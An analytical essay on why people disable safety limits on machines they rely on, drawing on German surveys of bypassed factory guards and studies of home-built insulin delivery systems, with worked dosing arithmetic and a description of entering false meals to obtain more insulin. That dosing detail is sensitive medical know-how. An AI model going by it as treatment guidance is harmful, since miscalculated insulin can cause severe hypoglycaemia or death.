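# Users who remove manufacturers' safety limits from the autonomous systems they depend on

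## What a safety limit is, and why people remove one

Many machines now act for their users. They dose insulin, steer cars, hold drones steady, and write and run programs. Their makers build in restrictions to prevent harm, but some users switch them off, trick them, or rewrite the software that contains them.

A 46-year-old German woman with type 1 diabetes described one such act to researchers. She uses automated insulin delivery (AID): a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Hers is open-source AID, meaning that users publish, build and install the program themselves, without a regulator's clearance. Her need for insulin changes over her menstrual cycle, and the program does not keep up. Changing the settings that describe her body's response to insulin did not help. Now she raises the background dose, and if that falls short she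 enters carbohydrates she has not eaten. The program gives more insulin to cover them. Her account comes from interviews with 12 women who use such systems, published in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* (Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2022), which lists "fake carbs" among their workarounds.

She broke nothing, changed no code and put nobody else in danger. Whether she removed a safety limit depends on what the words mean.

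A safety limit is a restriction on what a system does, where it runs or who must supervise it, which the maker builds in to prevent harm. Removal is any deliberate act by the user, by any method, that stops a safety limit from working as the maker intended. The predecessor of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, used much the same working definition when it studied factory machines in the early 2000s. It covered any act, by any means, that makes a protective device ineffective, so that a machine runs in a way its designer did not provide for or without the protection it needs.

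The international standard for interlocks (switches that stop a machine when someone opens its guard) defines "defeat" more narrowly. The final draft of *Safety of machinery* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), confines it to reasonably foreseeable acts that a person carries out by hand or with readily available objects. The definition is narrow because ISO is telling designers what they must guard against, and no designer can anticipate everything. The wider definition is more useful for describing what users actually do.

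A person depends on a system when it does a job for them that they can't easily do themselves or go without. Dependence comes in degrees. Someone with type 1 diabetes who sleeps through the night because a program monitors their glucose depends on it heavily. A driver depends on driver assistance while their attention is elsewhere, and a hobby pilot hardly depends on a drone at all. The degree matters because someone who depends on a system and dislikes one of its limits often can't switch to another product or do without, as other customers usually can.

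### Four kinds of limit

Limits on quantity cap how much a machine may do, such as the dose a pump will deliver, the speed of an assisted bicycle, or the height a drone may reach. Who the cap protects depends on the machine. A cap on insulin protects the pump's wearer and almost nobody else, unless the wearer is driving. Too much insulin can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which blood glucose falls so low that the person needs someone else's help. A cap on altitude protects people in aircraft; the drone's pilot is on the ground.

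Limits on place determine where a machine may run. A geofence is a software boundary that stops or restricts a machine in certain places, such as near an airport. A country lock disables a driving feature in countries whose authorities have not approved it. These limits mostly protect bystanders, but they also protect the maker, which would otherwise have to answer to the regulator of every country where a customer tried the feature.

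Supervision limits require a human to stay involved. Driver monitoring uses sensors and warnings to check whether the driver is paying attention while driver assistance is on. Some AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, stop to ask permission before they delete a file or spend money. These checks directly benefit users, as well as anyone in the car's path or affected by the agent's work. They also benefit makers, who can argue after an accident that the human was responsible because a human was required to watch.

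Content limits restrict what a system will produce. The main example is refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline requests its developer considers harmful. Refusals mostly protect third parties, such as the target of a fraud. They sometimes protect the user, as when a request concerns self-harm, and they nearly always protect the developer's reputation.

Most limits therefore serve several people at once, in proportions the user cannot see. Whom a limit protects affects both how much its removal matters and why a user might remove it. Removal can create risk to self, meaning harm to the person who removed the limit, or risk to others, meaning harm to people who did not choose the removal. A limit that protects only strangers restricts the user without benefiting them, and a user who suspects that it mainly shields the maker has even less reason to tolerate it.

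### What counts as removal

Repair restores a machine to the state the maker intended, including its limits. Someone who opens a guard to fix a jam and then leaves it open has gone from repair to removal. Machine-safety engineers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that the designer did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can bring about. Removal is the kind of misuse in which the user disables the limit itself. In ordinary misuse the limits still work, though they may not prevent harm, as when someone forgets to enter a large lunch into an insulin pump or trusts driver assistance in thick fog.

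An outsider's attack can exploit the same weakness that an owner uses to remove a safety limit. Loop, an openly published program for automated insulin delivery, at first relied on insulin pumps that could receive unsecured remote commands, according to *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*. Such a weakness lets owners improve their own treatment, but it could in principle also let a stranger interfere with it. An attack differs from a removal in who acts and whether the person at risk agreed.

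Unlocking a paid feature without paying also bypasses a restriction, but one that exists to earn money. A rough test is whether the maker would lift the restriction for a fee if nothing else about the user or the place changed. If so, it isn't a safety limit. Some features have both kinds of restriction. A driving feature can require payment and also be locked by country, and a user who unlocks it has removed a safety limit as well as avoided the fee.

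The false meals are harder to classify. An AID program gives only as much insulin as the glucose readings and the declared food justify, and declaring a meal that does not exist lifts that restraint. By the definition above, then, the woman did remove a limit on quantity, at risk to herself. Her false entries resemble a defeat device, a hardware add-on that makes a safety check falsely report that all is well.

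Makers of commercial insulin pumps warn against false meal entries. MiniMed says that entering carbohydrates the user isn't eating can cause low glucose and affect how the automation delivers insulin. Beta Bionics cautions that announcing a larger meal than the real one could lead to severe hypoglycaemia and make later meal doses less effective. The danger arises because a pump can withhold further insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, a guide for clinicians, therefore warns that closed-loop systems cannot make up for excessive doses given for overestimated carbohydrates. Even so, Resi, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian medical societies, mention false entries as a way to get around a dose reduction that the user cannot switch off.

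Two details complicate the verdict. First, the same MiniMed leaflet advises people who enter a meal late to declare less than they ate. That entry is also untrue, but the user is following the maker's instructions, so it doesn't remove a limit. An inaccurate entry counts as a removal only if it works against the limit. Second, the German woman's program was made by fellow patients, not a company, and they publish it partly so that people can adjust it to themselves. Her act still counts as a removal, and I think most engineers would agree, but only in the narrow sense that the program doses on the assumption that declared meals are real.

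Calling an act "removal" does not imply that it was wrong. Suppose a pilot has official clearance to fly near an airport, but the drone will not take off because its software has no record of the clearance. If the pilot applies to the maker and the maker unlocks the drone, the limit has worked as intended. If the pilot installs altered software instead, that is removal, even though the flight is lawful and may pose no more risk to others than the authority had already accepted.

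A user who turns off a warning through a menu the maker supplies has not removed a safety limit, because the maker chose to make the warning optional, though an accident can still follow. This distinction will matter for AI agents, since some makers supply a switch that turns off permission requests. But the maker's intent can be unclear, as it is with some factory machines. Among 202 bypassed machines that German inspectors examined, DGUV counted 19 where the maker's own service staff had shown people how to bypass the guard, and ten where the means of doing so, such as a code or a key, came with the machine. When service staff teach the bypass, the maker's designers and technicians intend different things. The design and written instructions are probably the better guide to what the maker intended, but a worker who learned the bypass from the maker's technician could fairly disagree.

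### Bypassed guards on factory machines

Those 202 machines come from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), an unusually detailed study of why people disable protection. It was done for the German accident insurers, whose inspectors kept reporting severe injuries at machines with disabled guards. The insurers could not tell from their own statistics how large the problem was, because accident records had no code for it.

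The researchers used two questionnaires. The short one went to people from metalworking firms and to the inspectors who oversee those firms. Of the 940 people who completed it, about 65% were inspectors or safety specialists. Inspectors filled in the longer one on site, with the machine's operator if possible, whenever they found a bypassed guard or an employee pointed one out.

On average, the 940 respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were out of action, permanently or temporarily. Safety specialists employed by the firms put the share at a little under a third. Both figures are informed opinions, since nobody counted the guards. The insurers' press release overstated the finding. It referred to at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines, although the respondents came from metalworking and were estimating a share of guards. The 202 site visits cannot be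 used to correct the estimate because they covered only machines whose guards were already bypassed.

When an open question asked why people remove safety limits, respondents most often mentioned time. Faster work made up 22% of the answers, pressure of time or performance 14%, and higher output 7%, or 43% together. Convenience and guards that were awkward to work with also came up often. Ignorance or underestimation of the danger drew 179 mentions, about half as many as saving time. Most respondents were safety experts explaining the behaviour of others, so the on-site answers from operators are better evidence. About a quarter of the operators named faster work and higher productivity as the benefit. Others wanted to see the workpiece, clear faults or set up the machine more quickly, and over 9% said the job could not be done any other way.

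That last group may have been right. Some 30 to 40% of the machines with guards bypassed for automatic running or set-up offered no safe way to do the task with the guard working, so their operators had to either bypass the guard or fail to do the work as required. Most of the machines were not old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later.

The operators also thought the danger was small. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the hazard from the bypass at 2.53 on average, while the inspectors rated it at 4.23. Only 3% regarded bypassing as a sporting challenge. DGUV explains the difference in ratings by saying that people who work at an unguarded machine day after day without injury learn to believe that injuries do not happen there. Bypassing also brings an immediate benefit for little effort. It took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three quarters of cases nobody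 had to make or buy anything. In more than two thirds of the cases where workers had bypassed a guard for a particular task, they did not restore it when the machine went back to automatic running.

Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near-accidents had happened at the 202 machines. The researchers caution that the bypass was not necessarily the only cause, so the study cannot measure its danger exactly. Supervisors were often involved in the decision. Firms tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of the cases and expected it of their operators in about 14%.

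A later survey also suggests that safeguards are often defeated. For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, the insurers' research institute questioned 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were out of action on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. This estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, which was a share of guards in metalworking rather than of machines across all industries. In wood and metal firms alone, the later estimate was 39.6%. Of the respondents, 57.3% believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade. The institute recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which probably favoured people who already cared about the subject.

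The tasks that prompted a bypass had hardly changed. Respondents most often named fault-finding and clearing faults (63.3%), then set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%), all of which require someone to watch a moving machine closely. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also more likely to know of an accident caused by a bypass (36.8%, compared with 17.9%). Some of that gap could arise because people who know of an accident are also more likely to know what their superiors knew.

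The number of people hurt is much less certain. A French bulletin, EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), attributes an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year to the survey, but none of the survey's 16 questions asked for a number of injuries, so the estimate must rest on some further calculation. The evidence is even thinner outside Germany. SHP, a British safety magazine, reports that research cited by the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, found the practice widespread in UK engineering.

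### Designing the incentive away

Machine law at first concentrated on making guards hard to bypass. The European directive in force at the time of the 2006 study required that protective devices not be easy to bypass. If people bypass guards because the guards obstruct their work, a stronger lock makes bypassing harder but doesn't remove the reason for it, and may encourage them to find a cruder method.

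Later rules also address the reason people bypass protection. ISO's September 2024 version of the interlock standard has a clause headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and an annex on that motivation. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires guards to restrict access to the area where work has to be done, if possible without anyone having to remove the guard or disable the protective device. It also requires manufacturers to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse in their instructions, including improper uses that experience has shown might occur. In practice, a designer has to go through the tasks people will perform on the machine, including cleaning and fault-finding, and provide a safe way to do each. For set-up, that can mean adding an operating mode that lets a worker watch the tool move without being exposed to its full speed. The German institute has published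 an assessment matrix to help makers and buyers judge how strong the incentive to bypass a machine's protection will be.

There is some evidence that this is the right approach. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards. Only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but don't physically block access. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices hindering people less. That is plausible, but light barriers may also be harder to trick, and the survey does not separate the two explanations. It also does not compare machines built before and after the newer rules, so it cannot show whether the duty to design the incentive away has reduced bypassing.

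### Four candidate reasons

Taken beyond the factory, these findings suggest four reasons why someone might remove a safety limit from a machine they depend on.

One reason people remove a limit is that it blocks something they have to do, and the maker offers no permitted way to do it. The operators whose machines had no safe set-up mode were in this position. By her own account, so was the woman with the false meals, who had tried the ordinary settings first. When this is the reason, removals should become rarer once the maker provides a permitted way to do the task.

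A weaker complaint is that the limit is a nuisance. The user could do the job with it in place but finds it slow, distracting or insulting. Almost a third of the German operators regarded the guard as harassment and thought the machine didn't need one. Fewer of these users would probably remove a limit that interrupted them less often, even if it permitted nothing new.

Belief in ownership means believing that buying a machine gives you the right to alter it. The factory surveys provide almost no evidence about this belief, because press operators rarely own their presses. People who hold it would probably object even to limits that never get in their way, and most strongly to remote disabling, in which the maker switches off a function over the network after selling the product.

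The last reason is gain. The user wants money, output, an exciting film or the means to harm someone, and the limit gets in the way. A better-fitting limit will not satisfy that user, because the limit is doing exactly what its maker intended. Gain can be hard to tell from nuisance. Saving twenty minutes on a set-up spares the operator an irritation and gives the employer extra output, and the same person may remove a limit for both reasons. How people respond after a maker changes the limit is usually better evidence of their motive than the explanation they give.

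## Home-built insulin systems, how they work and how their users fared

Type 1 diabetes begins when the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone the body needs to turn blood sugar into energy. The disease killed people within months until doctors could treat it with insulin, about a century ago. People with the condition now inject insulin or wear a pump, and they must keep adjusting the amount to their glucose, food, exercise and many other factors. Too little insulin over the years damages the heart, eyes and kidneys, and a severe shortage causes ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can cause a coma or death. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Users of Open-Source Automated* (Cleal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes life with the condition as a feedback loop of data that never stops.

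Open-source AID automates part of that loop. It began with people who wore glucose sensors but could not access their own readings in real time. Some of them reverse engineered the devices, sent the readings to the internet and published the code. The same community, using the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting, later connected sensors to pumps. Its best-known programs are OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop. Loop dates from 2015, a year before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. Cleal and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 people now use open-source AID.

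### From a glucose reading to a dose

A pump delivers insulin at a background rate the user has scheduled, and gives larger single doses when the user asks for them, usually at meals. Open-source AID works mostly by changing the background rate. About every five minutes, the sensor sends a reading to the program, which runs on a phone or a small computer. The program forecasts where glucose will settle if nobody does anything, compares the forecast with a target, and works out how much more or less insulin would close the gap. It then sends the pump a new rate that lasts 30 minutes. It repeats the calculation with each new reading, so it often replaces a command long before the 30 minutes are up. If the connection fails, the last command runs out and the pump goes back to its schedule, according to *Automated Adjustments*, a page in the Loop program's documentation.

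The forecast depends on the amount of active insulin, which the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used, and on how far one unit lowers that person's glucose. The simplest version, described in the OpenAPS design document, multiplies these two numbers and subtracts the result from the current glucose. Fuller versions also allow for food the user has declared, which is how the German woman's false meals took effect, and correct for glucose that has recently risen or fallen faster than the insulin would explain.

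This example is illustrative and is not treatment advice. A person's glucose is 180 mg/dL and the target is 100. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40, and 1.2 units from earlier doses are still active, which should bring it down by 48, to 132. That is 32 above the target, and correcting it takes another 0.8 units (32 ÷ 40). To deliver 0.8 units in half an hour, the pump has to run 1.6 units an hour faster than usual. The scheduled rate is 1.0, so the calculated rate is 2.6 units an hour, but the system caps it at 2.0.

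At that rate the person receives 0.5 units more than scheduled over the half hour, instead of 0.8. If glucose is high, the correction takes a little longer because the program has to deliver the rest later. If the sensor was wrong, or the person goes for a run, there is less surplus insulin to push glucose too low.

### The limits that patients wrote

The cap in the example is one of several restrictions that open-source developers built into their programs. OpenAPS uses the lowest of three ceilings: the maximum set on the pump, three times the highest scheduled rate of the day, and four times the current scheduled rate. For a person whose schedule stays at 1.0 all day, the last two are 3.0 and 4.0, so a pump maximum of 2.0 would be the limit. The pump ignores any command above its maximum, so this part of the manufacturer's protection still works when third-party software sends the commands.

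Other limits exist only in the software. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* describes a ceiling on active insulin, above which the program stops dosing. The user chooses the ceiling, but only up to a hard-coded maximum of 3 units for a child and 12 for most adults. Loop cuts the background rate to zero if any part of its forecast dips below a safety threshold. It also will not adjust doses using a reading more than 15 minutes old, according to LoopKit's official documentation.

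The first OpenAPS algorithm could not give single doses. Pumps limit the size of a single dose but generally not how often a user may request one, so a bug that kept repeating the request could have delivered a lethal amount. By contrast, repeating an order for a background rate only extends that rate. After working with this restriction for some time, the developers reviewed it and, in effect, replaced it with several narrower ones. Their newer algorithm gives small doses around meals, each at most a third of the calculated insulin requirement. Before each dose, it checks the pump's records and reservoir and sets the background rate to zero for long enough that glucose can recover if the meal is smaller than expected.

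OpenAPS defends the cap on the background rate by arguing that, even in the worst malfunction, the user could offset the excess by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. This requires the user to be awake and notice the problem. Much of the appeal of these systems is that they work at night, when nobody may notice a malfunction for hours, so the argument is weakest when users depend on the program most.

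The limits a user removes by building such a system depend on what they had before. With an ordinary pump, a person must make each change of dose, so connecting a program to the pump removes a supervision limit. Someone who gives up a commercial AID system replaces the maker's controller, including its limits on quantity, with a controller that has different limits. Both kinds of home-built system still have limits, which guard against bad readings, bugs and typing errors. They are a weaker guard against a determined user, because anyone with the skill can rewrite published code.

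The glucose target is also a limit, though a less obvious one. If the target in the example were 120 instead of 100, the forecast of 132 would be only 12 above target, and the program would add 0.3 units instead of 0.8. A manufacturer that fixes a higher target therefore makes the system give less insulin, which leaves more room for error before glucose falls too low but raises average glucose. Some users resent this tradeoff. *Why #WeAreNotWaiting* (Braune, Gajewska and colleagues, 2021) quotes one who complained that commercial systems "hard wire an unambitious target" out of concern for legal liability.

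Commercial systems have since become somewhat less restrictive. By 2021, researchers who tested a tubeless commercial system described its glucose targets as customisable. But Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, report that some people still find the commercial products too rigid. The remaining disagreement is about how low a target a user may choose, and whether the manufacturer or the user decides.

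### Why people built one

Braune and colleagues surveyed 897 people in 35 countries between November 2018 and March 2019. The respondents were 722 adults with diabetes and 175 caregivers of children with diabetes, nearly all of it type 1. Of the about 500 adults who answered the questions on motives, 93.5% said they had built the system to improve their glucose control, 70.8% cited the lack of a commercial system in their country, and 68.4% said the treatments on offer had not got them to their goals.

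These answers mostly describe people who could not do something important by any permitted route, like the press operators who had no safe way to set up their machines. Other answers described something closer to inconvenience. Among the adults, 81.1% wanted to put their diabetes on autopilot and deal with the devices less often. Among the carers, 94% wanted to sleep better themselves, which matters to a parent who gets up every night to check a child's glucose.

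Few respondents seem to have been motivated by a belief in property rights over their pumps. The researchers listed 14 reasons and left a space for others, and the reason people most often added was autonomy. They wrote about taking control of their illness, or about a daughter who could now stay overnight with friends. Curiosity motivated 73.0% of the adults but only 47% of the carers, and out-of-pocket cost mattered to about a third of each group. Cleal and colleagues quote one respondent who said that hints that the project was not entirely legal had motivated them even more.

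Respondents could choose any number of reasons, and they chose them after building the system and seeing what it did. One adult built a system out of technical curiosity for a company event, planning to wear it for 12 hours, but never took it off. This person later reported that nearly every reason on the list fully applied to their decision to keep using it. The percentages are therefore a more reliable guide to what users value than to why they first built a system.

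They also come from an unusual group. The researchers recruited through Facebook groups and Twitter. Of the adults, 82.9% had at least a university degree, and about a quarter of all respondents worked in information technology. People who had tried the system and given up had little reason to reply. Self-reported time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 63% to 80%. That is a bigger improvement than in most of the studies described below, and the researchers noticed that suspiciously many of the figures were round numbers.

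Wilkinson and de Bock wrote in 2023 that people kept using open-source programs although commercial ones had become easier to get, and Cleal and colleagues say that uptake is still growing. These reports suggest that the lack of a commercial product was not the main reason for home-building, which should otherwise have declined as commercial systems spread. The user counts are too rough to confirm that growth. Braune and colleagues assumed about 1,500 users worldwide in 2018. A study of Loop estimated up to 9,000 users of that program alone in early 2020, based on orders for a piece of hardware the program needed.

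One remaining attraction of home-built systems is that they can free users from announcing meals, which commercial systems still require. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) write in their *Diabetologia* review, *Fully closed-loop systems*, that current open-source programs can run without meal announcements, and that in recent trials they held glucose at levels comparable to those of systems that need them. Several of the review's contributors have long worked on open-source automated insulin delivery. They acknowledge that running without announcements requires expert configuration, and that exercise and other causes of rapid change in the body's response to insulin still create problems.

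### What happened under supervision

The best evidence that open-source AID improves glucose control comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand published in 2022. The researchers assigned 97 people aged 7 to 70, about half of them children, either to a modified version of AndroidAPS or to an insulin pump with a glucose sensor but no automation. After 24 weeks, average time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% in the 44 people using the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the 53 people in the comparison group. After adjustment for the difference at the start, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or over three more hours a day in range. The effect did not differ detectably between children and adults.

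Because the trial assigned treatments at random, the automation probably caused the gap. No one in the trial used a commercial AID system, so it did not test whether a program written by patients works better than a company's. Wilkinson and de Bock note that results with AndroidAPS look similar to those in the main trials of commercial systems, but that no one has compared them directly.

Nobody in either group of CREATE had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. That is reassuring, but 44 people followed for 24 weeks add up to only about 20 person-years. When researchers observe no events, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the plausible rate at three divided by the time observed, or roughly 15 episodes per 100 person-years here. A trial of this size could easily have recorded none even if the true rate were 5 or 10 per 100 person-years.

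Supervision also limits what the trial can show about people who build a system alone. Participants could take problems to a study team that included five endocrinologists, five specialist nurses and two members of the open-source community. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* (Morrison, Chong and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most frequent difficulty for the staff in the first four months concerned the pump and its cannula, the fine tube that carries insulin under the skin, which came up in 24% of the conversations that researchers analysed. Someone building a system alone would have taken such a problem to an online forum.

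A Polish trial shows how much the two situations can differ. Gawrecki, Zozulinska-Ziolkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and glycemic outcomes of do-it-yourself AndroidAPS hybrid closed-loop system in adults*, assessed 100 patients and enrolled 12. They excluded smokers, people with depression or serious complications, and anyone who had needed help with low glucose in the past year or could not feel it coming on. Participants trained for three weeks and spent two days in hospital when the staff switched on the automatic dosing. They carried locked phones with identical settings, including a target of 110 mg/dL, and the medical team could watch their glucose remotely. Time in range rose from 68.0% to 79.3% over 12 weeks, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. Gawrecki and colleagues rightly limit their claim of safety to well-controlled, highly selected and closely monitored patients.

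An Australian trial was nearly as small, with twenty adults who used AndroidAPS for four weeks and ordinary pump therapy, without a continuous sensor, for another four. Their time in range averaged 76.6% with the program and 58.0% without it. Some of that gap may come from the sensor, because people who can see a glucose reading every few minutes can also act on it. Wilkinson and de Bock found it encouraging that no serious events occurred, but warned against assuming the same for everyday use, because the trial was short and the clinical team watched participants closely.

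### What happened without supervision

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* is the study that comes closest to ordinary use. It followed 558 Americans aged 1 to 71 for six months after they started using Loop. Participants set it up with the community's instructions, and the researchers gave no guidance on how to use it. Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, an improvement that appeared on the first day and lasted.

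The reported rate of severe hypoglycaemia fell from 181 episodes per 100 person-years before Loop to 18.7 afterwards, but much of this nearly tenfold fall probably comes from the way the researchers counted episodes.

For the earlier figure, participants reported how many severe episodes they remembered from the previous three months, and nobody checked their answers. During the study, the researchers sent a prompt every week and reviewed each report. They accepted an episode only if the description showed that the person had been too confused or incapacitated to treat themselves, had a seizure, or lost consciousness. Some of the remembered episodes would surely have failed that review.

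A few people also accounted for most of the episodes in the early answers. Of the 247 episodes participants recalled, 162 came from 29 people, about 5% of those who answered. If a handful of people counted ordinary lows as severe, they would have inflated the rate. Even if their memories were accurate, some had probably started Loop after an unusually bad few months and would have had fewer episodes later even without it.

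A study of Control-IQ, a commercial controller, suggests how many self-reported events can fail a check. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate* followed 3,061 adults and children for a year and asked them every month about severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis. After making follow-up calls and checking device data, the researchers excluded 1,194 surveys that had reported such an event. Their published rates imply that fewer than 400 events remained. If the same proportion of the events Loop users recalled had failed a check, the starting rate would have been about 40 instead of 181, and Loop would have roughly halved it. Nobody knows the true proportion, and people may answer a monthly survey differently from a single question about the past.

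The sensor data, which did not depend on participants' memory, showed a much smaller change. The median share of time spent below 54 mg/dL was 0.40% before Loop and 0.36% afterwards. Severe episodes are concentrated in a few people, so a median can miss them, but a tenfold fall should still have produced a clearer change. The researchers say that readers must interpret the tenfold fall in light of the different methods.

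The later figure is therefore the better one to use. In six months, 35 people had 51 confirmed episodes, five of which involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed one of the 51 to Loop, and it involved neither. The rate was higher in the first three months, at 27.3 per 100 person-years, which implies a rate of about 10 in the next three. Users may have learned from experience, or those having trouble may have stopped sending data.

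The results may also depend on who took part. Of the participants who gave their household income, 70% reported $100,000 a year or more. Participants also started with good glucose control. Their HbA1c, a blood test result that reflects glucose over about three months, averaged 6.8%, and doctors commonly advise keeping it below 7%. People with worse control or less money seemed to benefit about as much, but only 40 participants had an HbA1c of 8% or more, and only 33 reported an income below $50,000. The researchers left out 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they supplied too little data. Another 77 stopped supplying Loop data during the six months, though only 15 of them said they had stopped using Loop.

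Morrison and colleagues summarise a study that asked people why they had stopped using Loop. Of the 874 users, 46 had stopped, and they tended to be older and to trust the program less than those who continued. Some had found the settings a burden or feared their doctor's disapproval, and about a fifth said that Loop had not helped as much as they expected.

The Loop study followed people using the program on their own, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show how they would have fared without the program. One of its authors also worked for Tidepool, a company that planned to use the data to get a commercial version cleared. Neither fact makes the results wrong. CREATE can show that automation caused the improvement, but it provides little evidence about people using these systems on their own.

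Results for children are more mixed than the adult studies suggest. Morrison and colleagues found 62 papers and conference abstracts published up to the end of 2021, none of them a randomised trial, and in their abstract they describe improvements "without any reported safety compromises". Two of the Czech studies they cover give some reason for caution. In one, 18 schoolchildren switched from a sensor-equipped pump to AndroidAPS for six months. Their time in range improved, but the share of time they spent slightly low, between about 54 and 68 mg/dL, rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. In the other, at a three-day ski camp, 22 children spent 5% of the time below range with AndroidAPS and 3% with the comparison pump, a difference that could easily be chance. Mild lows are not severe hypoglycaemia, and neither study linked them to injury, but they do mean that better average control can come with more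 time below range.

### The 2019 overdose

In May 2019, the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes systems after a report of one injury. A patient's home-built system received repeated, falsely high glucose readings and gave too much insulin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning*. The patient needed medical treatment and survived. It was unclear whether the glucose values or the software was at fault.

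Suppose that in the worked case the person's true glucose is 180 but the sensor reads far higher for three hours. The program keeps commanding more insulin, so the pump runs at the cap of 2.0 units an hour, one unit an hour above the schedule. The three extra units will eventually lower glucose by another 120. The person was already heading for 132, so if nobody intervenes the forecast is now 12 mg/dL, low enough to kill. The cap slows the build-up of insulin, which gives somebody time to notice. A low enough ceiling on active insulin could stop the build-up altogether.

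A single confirmed case shows that these systems can injure someone, but not how often they do, and the published case reports are little help in estimating the rate. Morrison and colleagues found 12 such reports covering 20 people, including ten who used a system during pregnancy, a woman who fasted during Ramadan, and a man whose glucose stayed in range while he ran a half marathon. Nearly all the reports describe success. People write up a good pregnancy more readily than an overdose, and users who are going against a regulator's advice may hesitate to report problems.

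### Harm from approved devices

Approved devices have also been linked to injuries and deaths. In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors, about 3 million in all, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025). The American College of Physicians' *Alert on continuous glucose monitors* (2025) records that by 14 November Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. About 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths had occurred in the United States. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* places the recall in the most serious class and lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026.

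The readings in the 2019 case were too high, but these sensors showed glucose as lower than it was, so people might eat unnecessarily or skip insulin they needed. An automated system acting on such a reading would also withhold insulin. Open-source AID generally relies on approved sensors, so its users are exposed to manufacturers' faults as well as their own.

Supervised trials of automated systems have also recorded injuries. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, counted 19 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia and eight of ketoacidosis among 841 young people. Seven of the eight ketoacidosis cases occurred in the groups that used automation. The trials were too small to establish whether automation raised or lowered the risk of severe hypoglycaemia.

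The injury figures for Abbott's sensors and for home-built systems can't be meaningfully compared as rates. Some 736 injuries among 3 million sensors is about one for every 4,000 sensors, which looks similar to one overdose among roughly 10,000 users, but each user gets through many sensors. The reports were also gathered differently. Abbott collected complaints from around the world about a known fault, whereas no company collects complaints about a program that volunteers publish, so there may have been overdoses that never became public.

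Even for approved systems, nobody outside the companies can calculate a proper rate of adverse events from complaints. *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas* examined reports about four commercial devices in the FDA's public database from 2016 to September 2023. Sales figures are confidential, so the researchers could not determine how many devices were in use. They also had to assume how many events go unreported, and settled on a ratio of one to 100.

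Studies that followed a known group of people give firmer numbers, but they counted in different ways:

| Group | How the researchers counted | Severe hypoglycaemia per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Loop users, three months before starting | Memory, unchecked | 181 |
| Loop users, first six months | Weekly prompts, each report reviewed | 18.7 |
| Control-IQ users, adults | Monthly surveys, checked against calls and device data | 9.8 |
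| Control-IQ users, aged 6 to 17 | Monthly surveys, checked against calls and device data | 9.3 |

Loop users may have had twice as many severe episodes as people with a commercial system, as the table suggests, but weekly questions catch events that people forget within a month. Loop users may also have run a higher risk from the start, because many of them were already keeping their glucose low. The researchers who studied Loop offer both explanations for why the rate was higher than in commercial trials.

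Morrison and colleagues also describe a small British study that offers a fairer comparison because it followed both kinds of user for the same length of time, six months. It covered 30 people with open-source systems and 38 with Medtronic's 670G. The open-source users spent more time in range, 78.5% against 68.2%. Severe hypoglycaemia was more common among the 670G users, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The patients were not randomly assigned to their systems, and the 670G was an early commercial model, so the study does not establish how today's products would compare.

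## How regulators and device makers responded to home-built insulin systems

Home-built insulin systems began with a security weakness. A demonstration at a security conference in 2011 first showed that someone could send commands to a MiniMed insulin pump remotely, according to *Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2021), an international consensus statement for clinicians. Patients used this kind of access to write programs that predicted low glucose and cut the insulin to prevent it. Those programs grew into OpenAPS, which also tries to prevent high glucose.

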